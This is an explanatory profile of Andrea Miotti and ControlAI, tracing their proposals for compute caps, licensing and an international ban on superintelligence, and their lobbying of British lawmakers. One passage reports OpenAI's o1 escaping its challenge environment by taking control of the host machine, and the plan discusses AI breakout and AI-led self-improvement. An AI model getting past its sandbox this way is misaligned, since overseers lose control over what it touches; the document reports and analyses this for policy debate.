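# Andrea Miotti, ControlAI and the campaign to prohibit superintelligence

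## From Conjecture's policy work to a campaign group, 2022 to 2024

Andrea Miotti is the founder and chief executive of ControlAI, a non-profit group that campaigns for a legal ban on superintelligence. He previously led policy work at Conjecture, a London company that hoped to make powerful AI safe through research. His demands changed along with his job. In 2023 he wanted governments to set up a single international laboratory that would keep developing advanced AI under guard while everyone else stopped. Three years later, in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) asked countries to prohibit superintelligence itself.

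Superintelligence, or ASI, means AI more capable than humans across essentially all tasks. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a looser term for AI that can do most of the work people do, though in 2023 many writers, including Miotti, also used it to mean superintelligence. Extinction risk is the risk that advanced AI causes the death of all humans. People who worry about it argue that nobody knows how to ensure that a system far more capable than its makers keeps to the goals they intended, and that humanity might not survive a failure to do so. Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI system. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Large training runs take so many that the totals are written as powers of ten, such as 10^24, which is a one followed by 24 zeros. Regulators like compute as a measure because it depends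 on physical chips, which an inspector can find and count.

### Conjecture

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in 2022. They and their early staff came mostly from EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that built language models and gave them away. Conjecture was a for-profit company that researched alignment, or how to make AI systems do what people intend. It was backed by venture capital, including money from the Stripe founders Patrick and John Collison and from Sam Bankman-Fried. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, reported that Conjecture had grown from four employees in late 2021 to at least 22, and that Leahy, the chief executive, spent much of his time talking to British policymakers.

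Conjecture's *A retrospective after 8 months of work*, from November 2022, reported no new method for interpreting or aligning neural networks. It also said that the company's attempts at coordination had not slowed AI capabilities relative to safety. "Our efforts haven't cut it," the staff wrote. This verdict gave the company a reason to try other means, and over the following year its public writing moved towards regulation.

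Miotti, whose title in 2023 was head of governance and strategy, did much of that writing. He also published summaries and transcripts of the "2022 Conjecture AI Discussions", a series of conversations about AI risk, on the forum LessWrong. In the comments, he wrote that people from Open Philanthropy (a large funder of AI safety work), the FTX Future Fund (Bankman-Fried's charity) and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had not been interested in taking part at the time. He added that people from Anthropic, the AI company, had also stayed out and had told Conjecture that their employer was strict about public communications and wary of bad publicity. ControlAI later repeated, much more forcefully, the complaint that people who fear AI in private say too little in public.

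Conjecture's *AGI in sight* (2023), an essay Miotti wrote with Alfour that February, shows what he believed at this point. They saw a "significant probability" of AGI in less than five years, that is, before February 2028. They could think of no obstacle that would last more than six months once someone tried to remove it. They wrote that nobody could make language models truthful, explain how a large model reached its decisions, or predict what the next one would be able to do, and that companies were racing regardless, with no regulation anywhere having slowed them.

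Several machine-learning researchers objected on LessWrong. One did not want readers to think the essay's view was common in the field, and another offered to bet that ten authors from the main conferences could name more than ten well-defined obstacles. The argument could not get much further, since Miotti and Alfour had asked readers who knew of an obstacle to say so without describing it, presumably to avoid helping anyone remove it. The essay advised readers to ask people at AI companies what their plans were and pass on the answers, but it did not propose a law.

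By the autumn Miotti had a proposal, which he set out in a TIME opinion article, *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe*. He compared AGI to the atomic bomb, which was followed by the creation of CERN, the European physics laboratory, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors the world's uranium. He wanted an equivalent institution for AI, with a monopoly on dangerous research and a worldwide limit on compute outside it. He also compared AI to lethal pathogens, which governments either forbid people to engineer or confine to laboratories at the highest level of biosafety, while most drug research continues under an ordinary regulator.

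### Three papers on limiting compute

The article was a popular version of an October 2023 paper, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed that the consortium's member states forbid every training run above a set amount of compute, and suggested a limit of 10^24 FLOP. Cloud-computing companies would enforce the limit, because almost all AI developers rent machines from these companies, which already track the size of the jobs they run. Members would also withhold advanced chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment from countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

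Only MAGIC could train models above the limit. The plan was for this international body to build advanced AI: "The aim is not absolute prohibition, but careful stewardship." MAGIC's scientists would begin with models at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, and try to reach the same abilities with designs they could understand and prove safe. They would slowly go further if they succeeded, and otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. The first products would be narrow scientific tools like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, and all members would share the results. General-purpose systems would come later, if at all. The site would have no internet connection, and the staff would accept background checks, monitoring of their private lives, and secrecy agreements they could be imprisoned for breaking. A footnote suggests Singapore as a location.

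Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledged that a compute limit works only while compute remains a good proxy for capability, and that better algorithms keep getting more out of the same number of operations. They proposed lowering the limit over time. That would delay the problem, but a falling limit eventually reaches machines that ordinary firms own, which are much harder to police than a few cloud providers. They also conceded that there was little evidence yet for safer designs, and that a single laboratory might make slower progress than many. They did not discuss political feasibility.

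In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) made MAGIC part of a larger programme. Akash Wasil was then at ControlAI, and Miotti signed as a member of both ControlAI and Conjecture, which shows that his two jobs overlapped in 2023. They proposed two limits. Above a "moratorium threshold", again 10^24 FLOP or roughly the size of ChatGPT, only MAGIC could develop AI. Between this and a lower "danger threshold", a company would first have to convince a regulator that the risk of extinction was acceptably low. Work below the danger threshold would carry on as before. MAGIC would revise the figures as techniques improved. Miotti and Wasil warned that too low a limit would let AGI slip through and too high a limit would hold up safe work, when the reverse is true.

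The rule for the middle band, which they called "gating critical experiments", put the burden of proof on the developer. They borrowed this from nuclear safety, where an American operator has to show that a reactor will raise cancer risks for its neighbours by less than 0.1%. For AI they suggested evidence that a system cannot deceive people on its own initiative, or that breaking its safeguards would cost an attacker more than, say, $100,000. But they admitted that experts did not know how to demonstrate safety of this kind. If no developer could supply the evidence, the rule would in effect be a ban until one could.

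Here they criticised the "responsible scaling policy", a voluntary document in which an AI company promises that, as its models grow, it will test them for dangerous abilities and add safeguards accordingly. Anthropic had just published one. Miotti and Wasil objected that such a policy treats a model as safe until a test shows otherwise, that no complete list of dangerous abilities exists to test for, and that a company could drop its promises if it judged a competitor reckless enough. They also wanted an "AI kill switch", which would include officials who watch for emergencies, a direct line to the companies and data centres, and the power to halt a training run or withdraw a model quickly. Governments would rehearse using it every few months, for example by working with OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

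On 1 November 2023, Miotti and Wasil published the legal text, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Its main provision would ban the development of AI systems above an agreed compute threshold. *Taking control*, which cites the draft, recommends starting such a moratorium at 10^24 FLOP. Signatories would also test emergency plans, protect whistleblowers, promise not to start an arms race and negotiate the creation of an international enforcement agency. The treaty would not itself create a laboratory, but in *Taking control* Miotti and Wasil present it as the way to establish MAGIC.

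The programme as a whole therefore leaves a way for somebody to build advanced AI eventually. Miotti's later position is closer to this than the word "ban" suggests. When asked in 2026 what would follow a victory, he wrote that it was unclear whether the work would ever include developing superintelligence safely under adequate institutions, but that a globally enforced ban had to come first. The 2023 programme proposed the ban and the laboratory together, and Miotti later dropped the laboratory from his proposal.

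### ControlAI and its short campaigns

ControlAI's *About Us* lists Miotti as "Founder & CEO" and names no co-founder. An older LessWrong profile describes him as founder and executive director. ControlAI is a private company limited by guarantee in Britain, a common form for non-profits. In the United States it is a 501(c)(4), a kind of non-profit that may lobby. The ties to Conjecture remained close. Adam Shimi, who had run Conjecture's incubator for new researchers, became a policy researcher at ControlAI. Alfour advises the group, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking.

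ControlAI began in 2023 with the AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. "Responsible capabilities scaling" was on the agenda, and ControlAI set out to discredit it on a website named after the phrase. The group wanted governments to acknowledge the extinction risk, agree on limits to scaling and commit to an international body, instead of relying on voluntary promises. It also commissioned a YouGov poll of British voters, in which 78% supported a "global watchdog" for powerful AI and 74% thought the government should prevent AI from "reaching superhuman capabilities". Those are large majorities, but an advocacy group chose the questions, and respondents could agree without giving anything up.

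Before the summit, Miotti and Wasil had written down what would count as success. An "adequate" summit would accept that continued development posed an extinction risk and agree in principle to limit it, while an "excellent" one would commit to concrete limits and to ending the race. Their timetable had a second summit receiving the treaty six months later and most of the major AI powers signing it within a year. Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, wrote that the British had not come close to solving every policy problem, and saw the delegates as starting a long effort to balance managing risk with encouraging innovation. Neither of Miotti and Wasil's deadlines was met, and Miotti was still asking for a treaty in June 2026.

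ControlAI's next campaign was on the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. In late 2023, negotiators disagreed most sharply over whether the law should bind developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models underneath products like ChatGPT. The Act adopted in 2024 does bind them, and it adds duties for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. That threshold is ten times the limit in Miotti's papers, and developers who cross it must complete paperwork and testing, whereas Miotti had wanted a prohibition. Many organisations lobbied over this part of the law, and how much ControlAI influenced the result is unknown.

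The deepfakes campaign was the longest and produced the most. Deepfakes are synthetic images, video or audio that imitate real people. Existing laws, where there were any, mostly applied to the people who made or spread them. ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes* describes a ban "across the supply chain", which would also cover the companies whose models and services make deepfakes possible. Miotti argued for it on Talk TV in January 2024 and in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* in February. ControlAI counted 64 supporters among UK legislators, including members of both Houses of Parliament and of the Scottish Parliament, where a motion of 29 February endorsed the campaign by name. The group drafted laws for Britain and the United States and led a coalition, Ban Deepfakes, whose members came mostly from outside the field of AI risk. By August it had the support of the singer Annie Lennox,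 the psychologist Steven Pinker and the actor Ashley Judd, as Cumming (2024) reported for the Future of Life Institute in *Artist Rights Alliance, Annie Lennox Speak Out with Ban Deepfakes Campaign*.

According to press coverage that ControlAI collected, the Labour Party was considering a ban on "nudification" tools in March 2024, and the British government announced a crackdown on the creation of deepfakes in April. The government's measure made it a crime to produce sexual deepfakes, which placed liability on the individual creator, while ControlAI's central demand had been liability for the companies further up the supply chain.

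### Was the deepfakes campaign honest?

The campaign became an embarrassment two years later, when Alfour (2026) accused others of evasion in the essay *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*. Alfour argued that most politicians had never heard of superintelligence or extinction risk, and blamed AI policy organisations for avoiding the subject because they worried about respectability and the "Overton window", the range of opinions that the public will take seriously. Alfour urged these organisations to make sure that their staff mention extinction whenever they talk to politicians.

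Alfour admitted that his own side had once given in to the same temptation. He wrote that ControlAI had started with short-lived campaigns on Bletchley, the EU AI Act and deepfakes "to get things going funding-wise", and had talked about extinction "but also many other things".

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the confession was too mild. In the comments he called the deepfakes campaign misleading, saying it greatly exaggerated the problem, cherry-picked statistics and often relied on mood instead of argument. He guessed that ControlAI had also acted in bad faith, because its staff did not believe deepfakes were so terrible and wanted the regulation in order to slow AI down. He added that, leaving extinction risk aside, heavy regulation of AI because of deepfakes would plainly fail a cost-benefit test.

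Alfour defended the campaign page's content. According to the page, deepfakes are used for fraud, harassment and sexual abuse, and anyone can make one from a single photograph or ten seconds of recorded speech. He considered these arguments in ordinary language, backed by a longer report for readers who wanted more. He said most people find non-consensual pornography abhorrent whatever they think about extinction. He also asked Habryka how big a problem he thought ControlAI had claimed deepfakes were, and which passages gave him that impression, and invited him to write out the cost-benefit case.

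Alfour has the stronger case on the facts about deepfakes, because Habryka's comment did not identify any false or distorted figures. The group's motive is harder to judge, because true statements about fraud do not explain why a group whose founder expected AGI within a few years spent much of 2024 on the issue.

In 2026 Miotti himself responded to a wider accusation, that ControlAI's leaders had been "quite consistently deceptive" and had deliberately blurred extinction risk together with other issues. He said they had talked about extinction consistently for years and had been among the first to do so in the mainstream press. As evidence he gave his 2023 article in TIME and a dated list of public statements, starting with Leahy's address on extinction risk at the House of Lords in September 2023 and a Cambridge Union debate that October. The list runs to May 2026, the month in which Miotti's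 *Spectator* article *We are closer to AI extinction than we think* called superintelligent AI a spectre hanging over humanity. He also complained that Habryka had been making vague accusations for years, and asked for sources.

The early entries show that Miotti did not hide his views. Any journalist or legislator who looked him up in 2024 would have found an article under his name about AI annihilating humanity. But the list has no entry between October 2023 and October 2024, the period that includes the deepfakes campaign. Miotti offered only "a few examples", and the group's press coverage for May 2024 includes a story in *The Times* headed "Humanity has no strong protection against AI, experts warn", so ControlAI was not entirely silent on the subject. Still, its case to those 64 legislators rested on fraud, sexual images and misinformation, and Alfour has since said that money was part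 of the reason for running campaigns of this kind. This doesn't prove bad faith, because a person can think deepfakes worth banning and also find them a convenient place to start. But for most of a year ControlAI led with something other than its founder's main fear, a practice Alfour later criticized in others. The next entry in Miotti's list, from October 2024, is "A Narrow Path", a plan to stop anyone building superintelligence for at least twenty years.

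## A Narrow Path, the plan of October 2024

Miotti wrote *A Narrow Path* (2024) with Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport. The four took the extinction risk as given and asked what response would solve the problem for at least twenty years and leave the world stable. They also required that countries agree on the response, because one country forcing it on the others would create new dangers. Miotti described those dangers more bluntly soon afterwards on the Future of Life Institute podcast *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He said the alternative to cooperation is war, which between nuclear powers means nuclear war.

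He called the twenty-year figure a "forcing function". Setting a number means having to check whether the measures would hold for that long, rather than settling for ones that help a little. He expected superintelligence in three to fifteen years if nobody intervened, and thought governments might need most of two decades to build the necessary institutions and science. Some people he knew considered twenty years too short.

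The plan has three phases. In Phase 0, Safety, countries would immediately adopt laws to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Phase 1, Stability, adds international institutions so that those laws survive rivalry between states. Phase 2, Flourishing, concerns the science that would let people build powerful AI and keep control of it.

### What Phase 0 would prohibit

Phase 0 starts with a ban on superintelligence itself. ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), which Kasten sent to the US government the following March, words the ban as a rule that AI "must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks". That rule would be hard to enforce by itself because, as Miotti said on the podcast, intelligence has no unit of measurement and a developer may learn what a model can do only after building it. Phase 0 therefore also restricts precursors, which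 are things that bring superintelligence closer and that a regulator can monitor or a law can forbid.

One precursor is AI that improves other AI. If machines do the research, they can get past whatever limits the law sets, and faster than people can follow. But a ban on all software that helps to make AI would catch much harmless code, so Miotti and his co-authors coined the term "found systems". A found system is produced by a mathematical optimisation, which adjusts a huge set of numbers until the system performs well, rather than written line by line. Its developers then have to discover what they have made. Every large language model is a found system. The ban applies only when one found system improves another.

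Miotti's clear example of a prohibited use was GPT-4 giving considerable help with the development of GPT-5. Developers could still use AI to transcribe their meetings, and Nvidia could use it to design chips. It was less clear whether an OpenAI engineer could have a chatbot write code for the next chatbot. Miotti said that OpenAI and Anthropic were already speeding up their engineers' work this way, that the danger grew with the amount they delegated, and that courts would settle the edge cases.

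Phase 0 would also ban AIs that can break out of their environment, since a system that can do this can escape every other safeguard. Miotti's example came from September 2024, when OpenAI reported that its model o1, given a faulty computer-security challenge, had gained control of the machine hosting the challenge, started a new environment and solved the problem there. The model got past one boundary but never left the server. Miotti expected people to argue over whether this counted as a breakout, and wanted outside inspectors to decide. A company that found this ability in a model would have to remove or contain it, or give up the model.

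The last ban is on "unbounded" AIs, meaning those whose capabilities nobody can set limits on in advance. A bridge builder knows how much traffic a bridge will bear before it opens, but AI developers may still be finding new abilities in a system a year after its release. The plan would require a developer to state beforehand which dangerous things a system cannot do, and to support this with a structured, evidence-backed argument called a safety case. That is easy for a narrow system such as AlphaFold, which only produces protein structures. For a general system, Miotti suggested that a company might show that the training data contained no chemistry and that the model had not worked any out for itself. He thought developers could in principle bound general systems, but said that nobody had done it.

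This admission may matter more than anything in the plan about compute. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes the testing of AI models as an immature science, and quotes the British government's AI safety institute as saying that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. If read strictly, the rule therefore has the same effect as the demand for evidence in *Taking control*, and in 2024 it would have removed most general-purpose chatbots from the market. Miotti instead stressed that AI development would continue, and predicted that at current rates machines would take over most labour even without superintelligence.

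### Licences and compute limits

The prohibitions apply to AI of any size. Larger projects would also need a licence from a national regulator. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief for use in any country, describes three kinds of licence. A developer would need a training licence for any run above 10^25 FLOP. A cloud company or data centre would need a compute licence if its machines can perform more than 10^17 FLOP per second, and would then have to track its hardware and verify its customers' identities. A firm that builds a product on a licensed model would need an application licence, which the regulator would grant automatically if the product adds no significant capability.

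There are also upper limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, lists under Miotti's name a ban on training runs above 10^27 FLOP and on computing facilities faster than 10^19 FLOP per second. A data centre running at the maximum legal speed would take 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years, to reach the training limit. A government that decided to cheat could finish a forbidden run sooner only by smuggling in more chips. Miotti compared this delay to "breakout time" in nuclear arms control, which is how long a state would need to make a bomb once it started breaking the rules. The two licence thresholds have the same ratio, so a data centre too small to need a licence would also take about three years to complete a run that needs one.

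The ban in Miotti's 2023 papers began at 10^24 FLOP, a thousand times lower than the limit in A Narrow Path. By late 2024 companies had already trained models above the old limit, and keeping it would have outlawed products that millions of people used. Miotti described the new cap on data centres as "pretty high", though it equals only about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and some AI companies already had larger sites.

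The licensing system has a second trigger to catch gains from better algorithms. Governments would test AIs on the tasks of people who work remotely, and would treat a model that outperformed those workers as if it had crossed a compute threshold. This is in tension with Miotti's prediction about labour, since an AI able to replace most office workers would probably set off the trigger. He may have been thinking of many narrow systems that each do one job.

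Developers who broke a prohibition could lose their licences, have their systems deleted by the regulator and face prosecution. In extreme cases, the regulator could dissolve a company and auction its assets.

### A training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose a company wants to train a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in a data centre rated at 5 × 10^18 FLOP per second. If the chips achieve 40% of their rated speed, the run will take 1.5 × 10^7 seconds, or nearly six months. The run uses more than 10^25 FLOP, so the company needs a training licence, but less than 10^27, so the regulator may grant one. The data centre's rated speed is also between the two limits on speed, so its operator needs a compute licence and has to check the company's identity.

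To get the training licence, the company submits a detailed plan for managing the risks of the model's intended use, including a procedure for shutting the model down. Its engineers may not rely heavily on an existing language model to develop the new one. The company also needs a safety case, showing for example that the model will not help anyone make a biological weapon, and must ensure that the model can't escape its environment. The application would most likely fail on the safety case, because there is no accepted method of making one. If the company got the training licence, a firm that wanted to build hospital software on the model would apply for an application licence, stating the purpose and the sector.

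No risk plan would be good enough for a training run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP. The company would not need a training licence for a run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, but it would still break the law if it used one language model to design another.

### Phase 1: keeping states in

No government will hold back its own companies for long if it suspects a rival is racing ahead. Phase 1 would therefore create an International AI Safety Commission by treaty, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The commission would monitor the world's stocks of compute and check that each member enforced the prohibitions and licences. Members would also monitor one another. Miotti compared compute to uranium, because very few companies know how to make the chips. Inspectors could begin by visiting sites and checking electricity use. Later, chips might carry a mechanism to confirm that a training run had a valid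 licence.

A second body, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD), closely resembles MAGIC, the international laboratory in Miotti's 2023 papers. Under national-security protection, it would do research too risky for private companies, but it would not build superintelligence. It would share with the member states whatever it had proved safe.

States would have several reasons not to defect. A state that defected would lose access to GUARD's results and face sanctions from other members, and the data-centre cap would give those members time to react. The main reason is that superintelligence would also kill the people of the country that built it. Miotti cited nuclear inspections, the ban on human cloning and the Biological Weapons Convention as precedents for restraint. The convention is a mixed example, because it has no inspectors and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret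 weapons programme after signing it.

Gus Docker, the podcast's host, asked why a country like Nigeria should expect to receive anything from GUARD, given that a powerful discovery is often useful to attackers too. Miotti agreed that misuse would remain a problem and said GUARD might release some results only to member governments. That weakens the offer, since GUARD will often have the most reason to withhold the most valuable discoveries.

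Docker also raised the worry that a body able to stop everyone on Earth from building something would have authoritarian power. Miotti answered that people are also forbidden to build nuclear weapons in their backyards, and few consider this tyranny. He added that if dangerous AI spread to every household, staying safe would require far more intrusive surveillance. For the same reason, he opposed letting companies publish the weights (the numbers needed to run a copy) of sufficiently powerful models.

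### Phase 2: what the plan would allow

Phase 2 allows "transformative AI", which could automate almost any work people wanted to hand over but would remain a tool under human control. Developers would first need a science of intelligence and a way to measure it. Miotti compared intelligence to temperature, which people could feel long before they had a scale for it. With a scale for intelligence, governments could find the point where a system becomes able to overpower humans and keep development a safe margin below it. Developers would also specify exactly what a system may and may not do and prove mathematically that it complies, as engineers have done for some military helicopter software. Miotti conceded that such proofs are costly and suggested starting with a system's core parts.

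Docker doubted that science works in this order. The steam engine came before the theory that explains it, and engineers learned from the failures. Miotti replied that people can learn from an exploding factory because most of them survive it. This is a good argument for wanting the theory first, but it is no reason to think twenty years will be enough to find one.

In *Preventing unsafe superintelligence*, David Wood (2024), a futurist who had chaired a webinar with Miotti, described the Phase 0 measures as being as good a starting point as any he had seen. But he wanted the agreement to say from the start that it might change, depending on how the science went. Governments would halt all major improvements to AI if it went badly, and could let a single international body build superintelligence if it went well.

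### Objections from readers and red-teamers

When the plan appeared on LessWrong, one reader objected to the ban on AIs improving AIs, arguing that it covered few dangers the other rules missed and that any version strong enough to work would be too unpopular to pass. One of the plan's writers asked whether the reader still thought so after seeing the definition of found systems, which confined the ban to a very small subset of AI activities. The reader replied that the definition seemed to include nearly all useful AI, including ChatGPT, and that the ban was therefore "still fairly onerous".

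They were partly arguing about different things. ChatGPT is a found system, but the ban would still let anyone use it to write a letter or fix a website, and would only stop AI companies from using it in earnest to build its successor. The ban therefore takes nothing directly from most people but forbids the companies something they badly want to do, which supports the reader's point about unpopularity.

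Another reader checked the sources behind the plan's introduction and judged about half of its claims to be sound. For the claim that AI can rival humanity, the plan cited a March 2023 magazine article whose writer had given ChatGPT an IQ test. The reader thought the claim was probably true but the source was poor.

In June 2025 Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, held a "ControlAI Policy Sprint" in which participants red-teamed the plan, looking for weaknesses. One entry, *Red Teaming A Narrow Path* (Giftson T, 2025), reviewed all six of the plan's policies. It corrected vague definitions and found that the rules on AI capabilities were technically unsound, that states needed more incentives to sign, that the licensing system was inequitable and that the plan did not provide for rare, extreme events. It proposed that oversight start with chip manufacturing.

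As an example of the complaint about definitions, a company could argue for years over whether GPT-4 had given "considerable" help. The lack of incentives looks most serious in China's case. The plan relies on regulators who are adequately independent of politics, but Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party. China has a reason to cooperate while it needs foreign chips, but that reason will fade as its own chips improve.

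### Two later plans

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit training, track chips and prohibit dangerous research until AI development could proceed safely. Its aim is close to Miotti's, but its limits are much stricter, as the figures in *How to Catch a GPU* show.

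| Limit | *A Narrow Path* | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Training banned above | 10^27 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| Further training of a finished model banned above | none listed | 10^23 FLOP |
| Training regulated above | 10^25 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
| Computing facilities banned above | 10^19 FLOP per second | none listed |
| Computing facilities regulated above | 10^17 FLOP per second (about 100 H100 chips) | 16 H100 chips |

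Both training thresholds in MIRI's draft are a thousand times lower than Miotti's. A training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which a regulator could license under *A Narrow Path*, would use thirty times the compute at which MIRI's ban begins. The lower thresholds leave a much wider margin for error in estimating how little compute superintelligence might need. They would also outlaw training models as large as those already in everyday use, which makes the treaty harder to win support for.

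The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group known for the scenario "AI 2027", instead proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers believe that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. In the scenario in their proposal, "AI 2040: Plan A", superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The group calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction.

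Plan A expects superintelligence to arrive in 2040. *A Narrow Path* calls for at least twenty years, which from October 2024 means 2044 or later, and gives no arrival date. The plans also disagree about who should have powerful AI. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of Plan A, one of the plan's principles is that several companies in several countries should reach similar levels, so that no single project gets far ahead. *A Narrow Path* would keep the most dangerous systems from spreading and put the riskiest research in one guarded institution. Having many builders makes an accident more likely, while a single institution would hold enormous power.

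### Better algorithms and AI researchers

Better algorithms could already weaken the compute limits in Miotti's 2023 papers, and twenty years is a long time for algorithms to improve. Suppose that the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, a cautious assumption given recent progress. After twenty years it would fall about a millionfold, so an ability that once took 10^27 FLOP would take 10^21. A data centre just small enough not to need a compute licence could do that much computation in under three hours. Restrictions on large experiments would presumably slow the discovery of better algorithms, but they would have to slow it enormously for the original limits to remain effective.

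Miotti and his co-authors knew this. The 2023 papers proposed to keep lowering the limits, and Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who would revise such thresholds as often as every couple of months. On the podcast Miotti also discussed models like o1, which do better by using more compute when they answer a question. A limit on training does not count that compute. He said that this "challenges" compute limits but does not invalidate them, because the plan has other defences. Over two decades the plan would have to rely mostly on those defences, mainly the prohibitions and the comparison with remote workers, and they are much harder to check than a building full of chips.

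AI-led research makes the problem arrive sooner. Once a company has one capable model, it can run thousands of copies as researchers without a new training run, so it needs no new training licence. The cap on data centres limits how many copies can run in one building, but only the ban on AIs improving AIs covers the work they do. In 2024 Miotti could still describe AI-led research as a matter of degree. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) credits the AI Futures Project with predicting that coding agents, programs that write software on their own, would rapidly take over in early 2026. On 10 November 2026 the project said it now expected an intelligence explosion in 2027, in which AI research by AIs speeds up further AI research.

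If that is right, the rule that the LessWrong reader wanted to drop is the most urgent one in the plan. Both later plans have a similar rule. MIRI would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence, and Plan A would forbid rapid intelligence explosions and make companies publish what happens in their frontier training data centres, including their training methods. To enforce any of these rules, an inspector would need to know what a company's engineers ask their models to do each day, and *A Narrow Path* says much less about how to find that out than about how to count chips.

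## Persuading lawmakers one meeting at a time, December 2024 to spring 2026

No government had asked for the laws proposed in *A Narrow Path*. In December 2024 ControlAI began writing to British legislators, most of them strangers, to ask for a meeting. In March 2025 it published its method as *The Direct Institutional Plan* so that anyone could copy it. The plan, which the group described as intentionally simple, even obvious, has two steps. First, campaigners write policies that would stop superintelligence and its precursors, much like those in Phase 0 of *A Narrow Path*. Then they brief lawmakers, officials, journalists and other people with influence in a democracy, and ask each of them to take a public position.

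Miotti explained the reasoning most fully in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, an appeal to donors that he wrote with Alfour and Alex Amadori in April 2026. The three argue that only the parts of government that handle security and foreign affairs can negotiate an international ban, and that officials there rarely take up a bold cause on their own. These officials respond to colleagues, family, legislators, voters and the news. The same worry has to reach them from many directions, because they can easily ignore a demand from one small faction.

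Miotti and colleagues think the worry also has to be about extinction. A ban would require a country to give up some economic growth and military advantage, and the ban's supporters would have to bribe or pressure the countries that held out. People will accept those sacrifices, they argue, only if they believe survival depends on it. A politician who is vaguely uneasy about AI, or mainly worried about jobs, will settle for a half-measure. They cite the environmental movement as a warning because, they say, it took in so many causes that it ended up opposing nuclear power.

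ControlAI therefore gave up campaigns like the one on deepfakes and has worked only on extinction risk since the end of 2024. Under the group's rules, staff who spend time promoting concern about job losses or autonomous weapons have failed. In the United States, ControlAI declines to support moratoriums on AI data centres because they do not address extinction risk, although they would presumably slow the growth of compute.

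Miotti and colleagues see politicians' ignorance, which Alfour had complained of in his essay, as the main obstacle. By April 2026, ControlAI had held more than 300 meetings with lawmakers. Most of them had never heard anyone explain extinction risk and did not know of the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, in which scientists and the heads of the leading AI companies called reducing that risk a global priority. The appeal cites Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as an example of evasion. He had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. When a US senator asked whether he had meant the effect on jobs, he talked about jobs and did not correct the senator.

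ControlAI's results suggest that ignorance is often all that keeps a lawmaker from signing something. But informing a government may not be enough to get a ban, because a minister can understand the risk and still be more afraid of falling behind China.

### From a cold email to a speech

ControlAI runs its lobbying like a sales funnel, counting how many legislators reach each stage. An adviser writes to a legislator without a prior introduction. If the legislator agrees to meet, the adviser explains what superintelligence is, why experts fear it and how countries could agree to prevent it. The adviser then asks the legislator to publicly support a short campaign statement, with their name and photograph on the website.

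ControlAI then asks supporters to do something harder, which is to speak out in their own words. It counts a speech in parliament, a newspaper article or an interview with a major outlet as a public declaration only if the lawmaker explicitly mentions AI extinction risk or preventing superintelligence, and the group had already briefed them. The last stage is parliamentary action, such as a debate, an amendment or a bill. In April 2026 Miotti and colleagues reported 120 supporters of the statement and 21 public declarations in Britain. Two debates in the House of Lords and one amendment had followed.

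ControlAI likes these numerical measures because a new graduate without unusual political talent can be given one and told to "make it go up". But staff may keep chasing the number after it has stopped tracking anything useful. When a reader raised this in a comment on the appeal, ControlAI answered that it had changed its goals before and had already added more ambitious ones than signatures.

### What the supporters signed

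ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* is four sentences long. It begins by noting that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI. It then praises specialised AI in science and medicine, and warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". In the last sentence, the signatories ask Britain to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

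The statement does not mention a ban, a treaty or a limit on compute. Signatories do not have to believe in the extinction risk themselves, since the opening sentence only reports what other people have said. The Labour Party had promised binding regulation in its 2024 election manifesto, so a Labour MP could sign just to ask the government to keep that promise. A signature therefore does not show support for prohibition, and a law that satisfied the statement might well be a half-measure by Miotti's own reasoning.

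The mild wording is useful because each name makes it easier for the next lawmaker to sign. But a September 2026 letter asking the prime minister to back a bill against superintelligence is a better guide to how many want a ban. More than 70 MPs and peers signed it, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

### 125 names

ControlAI's pilot campaign won the support of over 20 lawmakers in less than three months, more than one in three of those it briefed. By 5 May 2026 the number of supporters had reached 125. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. About three advisers held a little over 160 meetings, including a briefing for the prime minister's office.

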